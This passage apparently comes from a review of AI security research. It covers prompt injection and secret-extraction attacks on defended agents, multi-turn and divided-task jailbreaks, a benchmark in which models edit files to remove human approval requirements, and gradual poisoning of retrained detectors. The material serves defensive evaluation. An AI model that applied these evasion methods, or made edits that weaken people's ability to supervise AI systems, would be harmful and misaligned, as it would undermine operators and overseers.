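| DeAction | 0.0 | 70.4 | 74.1 |
| SnapGuard | 0.0 | 15.9 | 80.6 |

WARD-2B classifies pages as malicious or harmless, and DeAction checks whether each action fits the user's task. Both stopped every attack on the older pages but failed against most attacks on the new ones, even before attackers adapted. An evaluator could have found this weakness with a better fixed test set. SnapGuard did well on both fixed sets, and only the adaptive test revealed its weakness. It relied mainly on a measure of a screenshot's visual complexity, which the attacker could change by altering the page's appearance.

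The older pages required more complicated actions, which is partly why they succeeded only 35.1% of the time without a defence. Even so, most of the increase in attack success against the defences came from the new pop-ups. Averaged over all the defences, success was already about 81% on the new fixed pages for these agents and about 78% for agents that see only screenshots. Adapting the attacks raised both averages to about 92%.

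Zhang and colleagues also took pages that had reliably beaten a defended agent and tried them, unchanged, on agents with the same defences but built from two other models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Average success ranged from 84% to 95%, depending on the model and the kind of agent. An attacker could therefore develop a page privately, without alerting the target's operator through failed attempts. These rates apply only to pages that had already worked elsewhere, so they don't measure how easily an attacker can find such pages.

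Retraining WARD-2B on the new attack pages reduced their success rate to zero. But the retrained filter also flagged 77% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 39% for the other, up from about 1%, apparently because it had learned to associate pop-ups in general with attacks.

### A filter that held

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker much more time. They put three secrets, including an access token, in a chatbot's hidden instructions and had an attacker model try to extract them. The attacker sent ten separate messages in each round, then reworked the five best and tried new approaches in the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, served as both attacker and chatbot. An automatic score from 0 to 1 measured how much of the hidden text the chatbot revealed.

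The researchers compared nine configurations: no defence, six single defences, all six together, and five of the six together. After 25 rounds, only the undefended chatbot had revealed everything. They then continued until a defence reached a score of 0.9 or lasted 500 rounds. Screening the user's messages failed at round 39, written rules against revealing secrets at round 49, and markers around the user's text at round 84. Telling the model to rank its instructions by priority lasted until round 247, and placing the rules at both ends of the prompt lasted until round 277.

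When a defence failed, the score jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round after many rounds near zero, so a long run of near-zero scores was not a sign that the defence would last. Deep and colleagues warn that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds may greatly overestimate a defence. Their results suggest a higher minimum, since two of the defences would have survived a 100-round test and failed later.

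The only defence that survived was an output filter, ordinary program code outside the model that blocked any answer containing text that matched the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on this filter, alone or combined with the other defences, though they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000. If the attacks were independent, zero leaks in 15,000 would put the true rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. But each round of attacks built on the last, so they were not independent, and the figure would in any case apply only to this attacker.

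Deep and colleagues used exact matching both to filter out secrets and to count leaks, so a paraphrased or encoded secret would have passed the filter without being counted. They acknowledge this limitation. Their result is useful evidence that the filter blocked exact copies, but it doesn't show that the chatbot kept the secrets. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its product.

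The output filter had an easier job than most defences. It protected three short strings that its designers knew in advance, and a program can check for a known string without judging what an answer means. No argument from the user can change the result of that check. Running outside the model was not enough by itself, since the screening of incoming messages also ran outside it and was the first defence to fail. That screening had a harder job because there are far more ways to ask for a secret than to write it out exactly.

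This advantage can disappear quickly, as the library's chatbot shows. A filter could block every answer that contains the culprit's name, but the chatbot might still describe "the man who served the drinks". A reader could also ask about each suspect in turn and notice whose name is always blocked. When an agent sends emails, the harm comes from an action, and there may be no forbidden string to look for. Code outside the model can still restrict actions, as Progent's rules do, but someone has to specify in advance which ones are acceptable. For secrets, Deep and colleagues recommend the simpler solution of keeping them out of the model's instructions.

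### Layered defences

Companies rarely depend on a single defence, so breaking defences one at a time may exaggerate the danger. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss only 0.1%, provided the attacks are chosen without regard to the layers. An adaptive attacker instead looks for a text that passes all three, and the layers' separate failure rates don't measure how hard such texts are to find, if they exist.

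In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search attack succeeded against MetaSecAlign in 96% of cases when the model was used alone and in 64% when they added the PIGuard filter. When they used PIGuard with the ordinary Llama model that MetaSecAlign's developers had started from, the attack succeeded in 61% of cases, so the special training added no measurable protection to the filter's.

Deep and colleagues found a larger benefit. When they combined all their defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted some information, but none extracted a whole secret. Used alone, each of these defences failed almost completely within 277 rounds. However, the attacker sent single messages and did not build up an attack over a conversation.

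Attackers may do better with an attack designed for layered systems. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that such an attack succeeded in 71% of cases against a layered system that had held ordinary attacks to 0% on one set of harmful requests. The success rate was 33% when the attacker had no access to the target while preparing. Layers can slow an attacker considerably, but an operator has to test the whole system to find out by how much.

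### What an adaptive test should report

Researchers can describe a fixed test by naming the benchmark, the model and the defence. An adaptive success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tried, so they have to describe the attacker in similar detail.

Access includes what the attacker knew beforehand and what they saw after each attempt. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, their search program received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. A company that hides this score may face weaker attacks, so readers need to know whether the attacker in a test could see it.

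The number of queries is the most common measure of effort, but a report should also give the number of rounds and the computing power behind the attack. Rounds matter because an attacker who sends 800 messages in batches of eight can use the results of each batch to improve the next, which is impossible if all 800 are sent at once. Computing power matters because attackers can use a lot of it to prepare each query. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro at its maximum reasoning setting to write each batch of attempts, and a count of queries to the target does not include that computation. For human testers, a report should state how many took part, how skilled they were, how long they worked, what they stood to win and what they knew about the defence. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers full details of the defence, which their own contestants did not have.

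A single success rate at the end of a test doesn't show how many queries the attacker needed. It is better to report a curve S(b), the share of targets the attacker has broken after at most b queries. An operator who bans accounts after 20 suspicious messages can then look at S(20), and one who expects attackers to practise on a private copy can look at much larger values of b. Each point is still only a lower bound, as Zhang and colleagues note about their own limit of ten tests per page.

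As in a fixed test, the success rate depends on whether it counts attempts, attackers or rounds. In one of the human contests against MELON, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without the defence, but at least one contestant succeeded. Both facts are useful, but a company guarding something valuable will care more that someone succeeded. Deep and colleagues describe their leak rate as a percentage of rounds, but they report 0.4% for a test with 25 rounds, where one leaking round would be 4%. The figure must be a share of the 250 individual attacks.

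Reports also need to include how often a defence raises false alarms for ordinary users. DeAction was among the more resistant defences in the web agent tests, but it raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with one kind of agent. Since no test can prove that an untried attack would fail, Nasr and colleagues ask designers to try to break their own defences by hand, then release the code in a form that others can easily attack.

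## Attacks spread over many messages or sessions

In most of the tests described so far, a single text did the harm, so a defence could in principle stop the attack by recognising that text. Attackers can also spread the harmful content over several messages. An evaluator who scores each message separately may then find nothing wrong with any of them, because they are harmful only in combination.

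If innocent users make the same request as the attacker, a filter that sees only that request has to treat them alike, however accurate it is. Allowing the request is not a mistake, because the request is harmless on its own. To catch the attacker, the filter needs access to the attacker's other requests and actions.

The library's chatbot is vulnerable to three attacks of this type. In gradual escalation, a reader starts with a general chat about a novel and asks for slightly more about the ending in each message. In a divided-task attack, or decomposition attack, a reader asks in separate sessions who was in the house, who had a key and who was left-handed, then works out who the murderer is without the chatbot ever naming them. In the third attack, a reader asks an agent that looks after the library's files to tidy the list of protected novels, and one title disappears in the process.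 Days later, the chatbot reveals that novel's ending because the list no longer protects it.

### Escalation within one conversation

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested defended versions of a small Llama model against experienced human attackers in multi-turn conversations. Up to three people attempted each of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, with 30 minutes each. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-message attacks and counted the defense as broken on a request if any of the six succeeded.

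Against three defences, people succeeded on 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9% of requests, while the six programs together succeeded on 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3%. People's success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher. A successful attack took a person about 13 to 17 minutes on average.

In these results, low scores against automated attacks did little to predict how well human attackers would do. We can't tell from them how much of the gap came from having a conversation, because the people could also read each reply and change their approach, while the programs ran with default settings. A fair comparison has to give both kinds of attack similar resources. *MT-JailBench* (2026) does this when comparing multi-turn attacks with each other, by fixing the number of turns and retries and the rules for judging success.

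Results for newer models are mixed. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single-message attacks on the same goals, and that success rose with the number of turns. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found no such advantage when they limited every attack to twelve calls to the target model. They tested Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates gradually, and three single-message attacks on seven models. Crescendo beat the best single-message attack only on o3-mini, by 1.4 points. On GPT-5, it succeeded 13.0% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the best single-message attack.

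*ADVERSA* (2026) tested even newer models, but with only five conversations each. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in two and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one, all in reply to the attacker's first message. Across the whole study, the attacker succeeded by changing approach after a refusal only once. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) made far more attempts, using 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated jailbreak. Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 resisted most attacks, but in some part of the test, attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time against each of them. Those rates cover automated jailbreaks in general, so they don't measure the effect of longer conversations.

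An average can also hide which attacks benefit from a longer conversation. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of agents that authorise payments, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks by type. In one category, unauthorised transfers rose from 1 in 2,184 single-turn attempts to 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts, because of one technique that used forged receipts. In the other categories, the number of turns made almost no difference. Without the forged receipts, the benchmark would have shown little added risk from multi-turn attacks, so evaluators should report multi-turn results by technique.

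### Tasks divided into harmless-looking requests

Divided tasks are a greater problem for the models that refuse most. Brown and colleagues wanted to measure how much an attacker gains by combining a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that doesn't. They needed questions that the capable model would refuse and the weaker one could not answer, but the questions in most existing benchmarks had neither property.

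They had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an existing multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge to make them more clearly harmful. They kept a question only if three capable models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 biology questions and a smaller set on cybersecurity. The answer key came from agreement between models rather than from an expert, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

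The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, splits a question into smaller ones that look innocent. The capable model answers each separately, and the weak model uses those answers to choose a final answer. The researchers improved the splitting by training the weak model on 700 examples of how to divide harmless questions.

GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When the attacker divided the questions into smaller ones, it got 50.6% right. Some of these would have been right without GPT-5, since Qwen2.5-7B scored between 28% and 33% when it also answered the smaller questions itself. GPT-5's help therefore added roughly 20 percentage points.

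The gain also depends on which open-weight model the attacker has. When the attacker replaced the small model with Qwen3-235B, a much stronger one, it scored 73% with or without GPT-5. With Llama-3.1-405B, which refused more of the questions, the score rose from 34% alone to 71% with GPT-5's help. Evaluators therefore have to repeat a divided-task test as open models improve, because a defence that stops the attack prevents little harm if the attacker can get the same answer elsewhere.

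### Defences that remember earlier requests

A stateful defence uses a record of earlier requests to judge new ones. Brown and colleagues measured its benefit by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a model that screens individual messages, scored 0.60 on divided tasks and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Training it on examples of each raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

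The simplest form of memory keeps a user's most recent requests, but an attacker can push the revealing ones out by sending many harmless ones in between. The researchers instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a model judge them together. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the judge, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama-3-70B.

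Memory helped most when harmful requests were rare. When the detector was set to catch 90% of attacks and one in a hundred of an attacker's requests was harmful, only 1.5% of flags were correct without memory and 13% with it. Across all the mixtures tested, 13% to 19% of flags were correct with memory, so more than four in five were false alarms. (The paper calls the share of flags that were wrong a false positive rate, which normally means the share of harmless cases flagged.) The harmless questions in this test came from the same hazardous-knowledge benchmark, so ordinary traffic would probably be easier to distinguish from attacks. Even so, an operator could not reasonably ban people automatically on this evidence.

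The defence also assumes that the provider can connect a user's sessions, which may not hold if an attacker opens several accounts. Brown and colleagues reply that new accounts take effort and money, and that frequent switching may itself look suspicious. They point to a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which the attackers had split intrusions into plausible requests. Anthropic responded in part by finding and banning the accounts. Account records can evidently help in practice, but one detected campaign is no evidence of how many others the company missed.

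One alternative is to detect attacks without knowing who sent each request. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, trained a program to recognise fragments of the same harmful goal in a stream of requests from many users. A second program checks whether the requests merely share a topic, which reduces false alarms. TwinGate detected over 76% of harmful goals while flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. On a service that receives ten million harmless requests a day, a rate of 0.2% would mean 20,000 false alarms a day. In the paper's own tests, adaptive attacks succeeded 18% of the time.

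Later the same year, the lead researcher on TwinGate published a much less hopeful result with a different team. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that requests alone can't always reveal an attack, however well a defence analyses them. Suppose three new accounts each ask the library's chatbot one of the three questions that together identify the culprit. The library receives exactly the same messages whether the accounts belong to one reader or to three strangers, so any rule based on those messages has to treat both cases the same way.

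If innocent people who ask such questions mostly use long-standing accounts, a service can do better by being more suspicious of new ones. But this advantage disappears once attackers can try again after being blocked. The researchers tested ten defences on 91 divided tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same information. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too much. On types of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

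For the most dangerous subjects, an operator might raise the 1% limit and accept more false alarms. It could also ask for proof of identity, which makes sessions easier to connect but excludes people who can't or won't provide it. The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Keeping 30 requests per user stores less than a full history, but the requests that look most suspicious may be the ones a user least wants anyone to keep. A crime novelist's requests, for example, could look alarming. Limiting identity checks and long records to a few dangerous subjects seems better than applying them to everyone, and the library has no good reason to use either.

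### Lasting changes to a workspace

An agent that can edit files may leave something harmful behind even if every reply it gives looks acceptable. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this risk. (An older poisoning attack on network detectors has a similar name.) In each of the benchmark's 157 scenarios, a simulated office worker sends an agent 4 to 20 messages. The agent can list a folder, read a file and write a file in an isolated workspace, where its changes persist between messages.

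In one scenario, the user asks the agent to explain a company's rules for releasing software, then to correct an outdated threshold in them. The user mentions a deadline and finally asks for a change that would weaken the requirement for human approval. A separate model that doesn't see the conversation compares the rules file before and after the edit. The attack succeeds only if the file ends up in a state the researchers defined in advance as unsafe, such as one without the approval requirement, regardless of what the agent said about the request.

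The researchers tested nine models and scored 155 or 156 cases for each. All figures in the table are percentages. "Unclear" means that the agent changed the file but the judge could not decide whether the result was unsafe. The last column shows how often the agent changed a file after a harmless request.

| Model | Unsafe file | Unclear | Files changed on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.9 | 5.8 | 88.3 |
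| Seed 2.0 Lite | 87.2 | 9.6 | 93.5 |
| Devstral 2512 | 50.6 | 42.3 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7 | 19.2 | 81.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 37.8 | 23.7 | 64.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0 | 21.8 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23.1 | 7.7 | 91.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 83.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 65.0 |

Overall, 44.4% of attacks succeeded. Bisconti and colleagues count unclear cases as failed attacks. If every unclear case were unsafe, Devstral's rate would rise to 92.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 42.9%, would do worse than GPT-5.3 Codex, at 30.8%. The researchers also ran each scenario only once per model, so small differences in the table mean little.

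The highest rate, 93.3%, came from a small group of loss-of-control scenarios, in which the unsafe change weakened people's ability to supervise an AI system. Even the most resistant model failed in 70% of these. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that models may not recognise the requests as dangerous because they resemble ordinary office work.

The benchmark provides weaker evidence that the gradual build-up causes the failures. Attacks succeeded less often when the risky request came in the first message than when it came later, and most often when it came between the third and tenth messages. But the later requests belonged to different scenarios and may have been harder to recognise as risky. A better test would make the same request in the same workspace, once at the start and once after several harmless edits. In most scenarios, the risky request also appears in a single message, so a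 filter given the file's purpose might catch it without access to earlier messages.

The software around a model can also change the result. When the researchers ran GPT-5.3 Codex through OpenAI's Codex tool, the attack success rate fell from 23.1% to 3.8%. But the share of harmless requests that led to a changed file also fell, from 91.9% to 6.4%, so the agent was safer mainly because it hardly edited anything. Bisconti and colleagues recommend keeping approval rules where the agent can't edit them and requiring a person to authorise important changes. These controls, like the output filter described earlier, don't depend on recognising an attacker's wording.

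None of these attacks changes the model's weights. Escalation changes the conversation, splitting a task adds to what the attacker knows, and an unsafe edit changes a file that later work relies on. An operator who discovers the problem can end the session or restore the file from a backup and start afresh with the same model, although any harm already done remains. Data poisoning does change the weights, so a new session or a restored file doesn't undo it.

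## Slow poisoning of systems that keep retraining

A detector that was never retrained would become less accurate as the things it monitors changed. Networks carry more traffic every year, pumps wear out, and library readers switch novelists. Operators therefore retrain many detectors on recent data. They usually leave out anything that raised an alarm, so that the detector doesn't learn from attacks.

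This routine creates a feedback loop. An attacker submits something slightly unusual, but not enough to raise an alarm. The operator retrains the detector on it, which moves the boundary of what counts as normal a little towards the attacker's goal. The attacker can then submit something that the previous version would have flagged. In the earlier example of the library's retrained filter, the reader could do this by asking slightly odder questions each month.

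The poisoning attacker described earlier had to choose the poison before the defence existed. When a system keeps retraining, the attacker can test each new version and choose the next batch of poison to suit it.

### Moving an average

One example is a detector that stores 1,000 measurements, uses their mean as its centre, and raises an alarm for anything farther than r from that centre. An attacker who wants to move the centre in one direction can move it most by adding a point just under r away in that direction. This example assumes for now that nobody else adds data.

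If the detector keeps all its data, the first of these points moves the mean by r/1001, the second by r/1002, and so on, because each new point is a smaller part of the total. After i points, the shift is

r/1001 + r/1002 + … + r/(1000 + i) ≈ r ln(1 + i/1000).

Moving the centre by r therefore takes about 1,718 points, and moving it by 3r takes about 19,086. Each additional r multiplies the stored data by about 2.7, so distant goals soon become impractical to reach.

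Now suppose the detector always holds 1,000 points, and each new point replaces one at the current mean. Every replacement moves the mean by r/1000, so the shift after i points is r × i/1000. The attacker needs 1,000 points to move the mean by r and 3,000 to move it by 3r.

A detector that discards its oldest point each time is even easier to move. The oldest points lie around the original centre and keep the mean near it, so removing them helps the attacker. If the removed points average out at the original centre, the attacker needs only about 690 points to shift the mean by r and 1,670 to shift it by 3r.

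A detector with a long memory is harder for an attacker to shift, but it also adapts more slowly to legitimate changes. Suppose the genuine measurements move permanently to a new level within the alarm limit. A detector that keeps only the latest 1,000 points adapts fully after 1,000 new measurements. One that started with 1,000 points and keeps every point has moved only halfway by then, and one that started with a million would need another million to move halfway. Every memory length involves this trade-off, because a new point has the same effect on the mean whoever supplied it. An operator can add a second alarm that measures distance from a fixed starting point, but legitimate changes will eventually set that off too.

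Most attackers supply only part of the new data. Suppose the attacker's share is f and the genuine data keep arriving around the original centre. The genuine points pull the mean back, and they pull harder the farther it has moved. The shift c stops growing when the average new point lies at the mean. At that point c = f(c + r), so c = rf/(1 − f). An attacker with 5% of the data can move the mean by at most about 0.05r, however long the attack lasts. To move it by r, the attacker must supply half of all new data.

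In this simple model, an attacker who controls only a small share of the data can't make up for it by attacking for longer. A slow attack is more likely to succeed if the genuine data drift in the same direction, or if the detector starts to reject genuine data as abnormal once its centre has moved. It may also work better against a detector that learns something more complicated than a mean.

### Boiling-frog attacks on network detectors

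This kind of gradual poisoning is often called a boiling-frog attack, after the popular but false story that a frog will stay in slowly heated water. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested it on a detector for unusual network traffic in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008). Their data measured the volume of traffic on 54 links of Abilene, a backbone network with 12 nodes, in every five-minute interval of the week.

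The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. It keeps four patterns and tries to reconstruct each new set of measurements from them. If the part it cannot reconstruct is too large, it raises an alarm.

In the experiment, the attacker controls one node and wants to flood a network route with traffic (a denial-of-service attack) without raising an alarm. For a week beforehand, they add varying amounts of junk traffic to that route. Because PCA captures the main patterns of variation, its model of normal traffic comes to include large fluctuations on that route. The detector can then reconstruct more of the flood, so it is less likely to raise an alarm.

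The detector missed 4% of attacks when it was trained on clean data. Junk that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and an average increase of 10% raised it to 24%. The more effective of two methods for adding junk added more when traffic was already heavy.

In the boiling-frog version, the attacker increased traffic volume by about 5% each week. After three weeks, the attack had a 50% chance of going undetected. If each increase built on the last, traffic in the third week was about 16% above normal. That is more than in the one-week attack, so the extra junk may partly explain the higher success rate. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a 2009 paper from the same project, measured the trade-off more directly and reports that boiling-frog attacks need much less junk traffic than short attacks and take only moderately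 longer.

Rubinstein and colleagues found that keeping more than four patterns did not protect the detector. They proposed to test robust forms of PCA, which limit the influence of extreme measurements, and the group published a defence called ANTIDOTE the following year. Limiting extremes makes sense against large bursts of junk but probably helps less against an attacker who keeps every change small.

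Gradual poisoning has also been used on classifiers, which learn from examples of both normal and malicious traffic, in an attack that Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) call chronic poisoning in *BEBP*. The attacker takes points at the edge of the normal data and pushes them outwards until they almost reach the classifier's boundary. The classifier still labels them normal, so when the operator retrains it on them, the boundary moves towards the malicious examples. The attacker then repeats this with the new boundary. Li and colleagues say that earlier methods, including one by Kloft and Laskov, required full knowledge of the target system. Theirs needs the training data and the classifier's answers, but not the details of the learning algorithm.

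The attack targeted six classifiers over 15 rounds of retraining, with a poisoning ratio of 7%. On Kyoto 2006+, a collection of real network traffic, all six started with an accuracy of 93% to 99%. After five rounds, five still scored between 87% and 93%. After 15 rounds, all six scored between 41% and 57%, so an evaluator who stopped after five rounds would have missed most of the damage.

Although the attack added poison slowly, the total may have been large. If the 7% limit applied to each round separately, as the published procedure suggests, poison could have made up half or more of the training data by the end. Studies of gradual poisoning should report the total share of poisoned data as well as the amount added in each round.

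### Accumulative poisoning

An operator could monitor a model's accuracy and stop training if it starts to fall. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack to evade this safeguard. The attacker first feeds the model poisoned data that barely change its accuracy but make it unusually sensitive to a particular "trigger batch" of data. When the model then trains on that batch, its accuracy collapses in a single step, before the operator can react.

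To see how this works, let L(D, θ) be the error on data D of a model with weights θ, and let g(D, θ) be the gradient of that error. When the model trains on a batch B with step size β, its weights change from θ to θ − βg(B, θ). Its error on a separate set of test data V then becomes approximately

L(V, θ) − β g(V, θ) · g(B, θ).

The dot product on the right measures how closely the two gradients align. It is normally positive, so learning from B also improves performance on V. If it is strongly negative, learning from B makes the model worse at everything else.

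An ordinary poisoner tries to make the dot product negative by changing B alone. An accumulative attacker also uses the earlier batches to change the weights. If θ′ stands for the weights after the preparatory phase, the attacker's problem is to

minimise g(V, θ′) · g(B, θ′), while keeping L(V, θ′) ≤ L(V, θ) + γ,

where γ is the increase in error that the operator would tolerate. The attacker designs each preparatory batch so that its gradient serves two purposes at once: it reduces the ordinary error, which keeps accuracy up, and it pushes the dot product down. Finding the second direction means differentiating a product of gradients, so the attack uses second derivatives. The extra computation is modest.

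The trigger in this attack is training data, which may be completely clean, whereas a backdoor's trigger appears in an input to the finished model. An operator who notices the collapse and undoes only the last update still has a model that the same batch could break again. To be safe, they would have to restore a copy from before the preparatory phase.

Pang and colleagues obtained their strongest results in a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send a central server proposed changes to the model's weights. They first trained an image classifier on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, then ran the preparatory phase for 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell from 82.09% just before the trigger batch to 27.66% just after it, although the batch was clean.

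The server in that result used gradient clipping, a common precaution that shrinks any update above a certain size. The table shows accuracy, in percent, after the final update at different clipping limits. The figures for the single poisoned batch are from the most damaging of the four strengths tested, and those for the accumulative attack use the same setting as the result above.

| Maximum size of an update | Single poisoned batch | Preparatory phase, then clean batch |
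|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10.2 | 21.7 |
| 10 | 70.2 | 27.7 |
| 1 | 83.1 | 69.5 |
| 0.1 | 83.7 | 81.0 |

Without clipping, the attacker needed only one very large update to reduce the model's accuracy to that of random guessing among the ten categories. The preparatory phase became useful only when the server limited the size of updates, because it spread the damage over many steps, each of which could be small enough to pass. An evaluator who tested clipping only against single batches would have concluded that a limit of 10 preserved most of the model's accuracy. A much tighter limit stopped most of the accumulative attack as well, but clipping also slows ordinary learning.

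The attack was much weaker in online learning, where the attacker could only make small changes to the training images. A poisoned trigger batch alone reduced accuracy by at most 2.9 percentage points. Adding a preparatory phase and refining the trigger along the way increased the drop to 11 points. Changing a setting of the training algorithm as well increased it to 12, but someone who only supplies images can't normally do that.

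In most of these online tests, the attacker altered every image in the preparatory phase. When they could alter only 10%, the final drop was about 2 to 6 points. Both settings assume the attacker can read the model's current weights. This is realistic in federated learning, where the server sends the model to every participant, but less so for a company that trains privately on its users' data.

### A defence that compares old and new models

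An accumulative attacker tailors each poisoned image to the model's current weights, so an older copy of the model may respond to the image quite differently. In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) therefore run each new image through the current model and a saved earlier one, and measure how much the predicted probabilities differ. In their tests, the difference was generally larger for poisoned images than for clean ones, especially when the saved copy was much older.

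The defence, Discrepancy-aware Sample Correction (DSC), makes small changes to suspicious images instead of discarding them. The changes reduce the current model's error on an image, and DSC stops when the difference between the two models falls below a threshold. This is meant to undo the attacker's changes while leaving most clean images alone. The threshold has to rise during training because the difference between the models also grows on clean data.

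On CIFAR-10, the trigger batch reduced an undefended model's accuracy to 50.4%. Accuracy was 77.3% with DSC, but gradient clipping alone achieved 75.1%. DSC's advantage over clipping was also small on the other two image collections, at 0.5 and 1.6 points. On clean data, clipped models outperformed DSC by five points on one collection and by 1.5 on another. Judging by these tests, an operator who already clips gradients would gain little from DSC and would have to store and run a second model.

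The attack in this experiment was also less stealthy than the original. The undefended model's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 75.7% during the preparatory phase, and the attacker used the trigger after only one batch. An operator who watched accuracy might have noticed the drop before the attacker used the trigger.

Zhu and colleagues briefly considered an adaptive attacker who knows about the comparison and limits how far the two models may differ on the poison. As they tightened this limit, the drop caused by the trigger shrank from 30.0 points to 5.4. Avoiding detection therefore seems to weaken the attack a great deal. However, they measured these drops in a model without DSC and tried only one way of adapting. Other researchers have yet to show whether a different attack could avoid detection and stay stronger, as they did for many image defences.

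### Detectors in a water treatment plant

Industrial plants are a natural target for slow poisoning because operators have to retrain detectors as equipment ages. But plants also give the attacker less freedom, because a false reading from one sensor may conflict with genuine readings from others. For example, the level in a water tank depends on the flow into it and on whether the pumps are running.

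*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studies detectors that use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then tries to reconstruct them. It learns to reconstruct normal readings well, so a large error suggests that something is wrong. The data come from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore, and include recordings of attacks. In a typical attack, a sensor reports that a full tank is nearly empty, and the control system keeps filling it until it overflows.

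The assumed attacker controls a sensor and knows the detector's weights and when the operator will retrain it. The detector learns only from readings that raise no alarm. In the simpler of two poisoning methods, the attacker starts with an acceptable reading and moves halfway towards the one needed for the attack. If the new reading would raise an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller step. Otherwise, the detector retrains on it and the attacker takes the next step from there. The other method works backwards through the training process to calculate how changing the poisoned readings would alter the detector.

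Neither method could hide any of the ten selected attacks at full size. When the researchers made the false readings smaller, four attacks went undetected, although one of those needed no poison because its error was already below the alarm threshold. Adding two related sensors to the detector stopped three of the four, and halving the threshold stopped the other. Kravchik and Shabtai suggested that the physical relationships between sensors made the detector robust. They also thought its small size might have helped, because an attacker could not change its few weights without disturbing its predictions for normal data.

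A year later, the same two researchers and Battista Biggio obtained nearly the opposite result in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021). They used the same plant, type of detector and two methods, but changed other parts of the experiment.

| | Kravchik and Shabtai | Kravchik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10, as recorded at the plant | 7, simulated by altering normal data |
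| False readings | Often far outside the normal range | Changed by no more than the width of the normal range |
| Sensors in the detector | 2, then 4 in further tests | 3 or 4 |
| Attacks hidden by poisoning | None at full size | 6 or 7 with the simpler method |

The switch from recorded to simulated attacks probably explains much of the difference. In one recorded attack, a sensor reported 1.81 on a scale where normal readings ran from 0 to 1, and poisoning has to move a detector a long way before it accepts such a value. The simulated attacks were more moderate. The researchers simulated attacks because the recordings contained only the false readings, and they could not reliably reconstruct what the sensors would otherwise have reported.

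The number of sensors explains less than the first study suggested. Both studies tried two of the attacks on the level of the plant's first tank against a detector with the same four sensors. In the 2020 study, poisoning could not hide even a reduced version of either attack from the detector, but in the 2021 study it hid both. Several things changed between the studies, so the results don't show exactly which change mattered. The first result still illustrates why a failed search for an attack is weak evidence that no attack exists.

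Detectors that examined longer sequences of readings were harder to poison. With sequences of two readings, the simpler method hid all seven attacks using 1 to 11 poisoned samples, each containing many readings. With sequences of 30, it hid six attacks using 5 to 39 samples. The longer sequences slightly reduced the detector's overall accuracy.

Kravchik and colleagues found two other useful precautions. One was to lower the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.05, which caused no false alarms on the plant's data. The other was to run two detectors with different sequence lengths and raise an alarm if either detected an anomaly. On artificial data, an attacker who needed eight samples to poison one detector and five to poison the other needed 62 to poison both.

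Time remained the attacker's main advantage. In the artificial tests, an attacker with no time limit could make the detector accept almost any attack that its design allowed it to reproduce, so the tests stopped each attempt after 300 rounds. Many successful attempts used several times more poisoned data than original training data. In a real plant, an attack that long would give operators more chances to notice it, and natural changes in the equipment might undo its effects. The precautions are therefore worthwhile even if they only prolong the attack, provided that somebody is checking the plant in the meantime.

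### Attackers who intervene at every update

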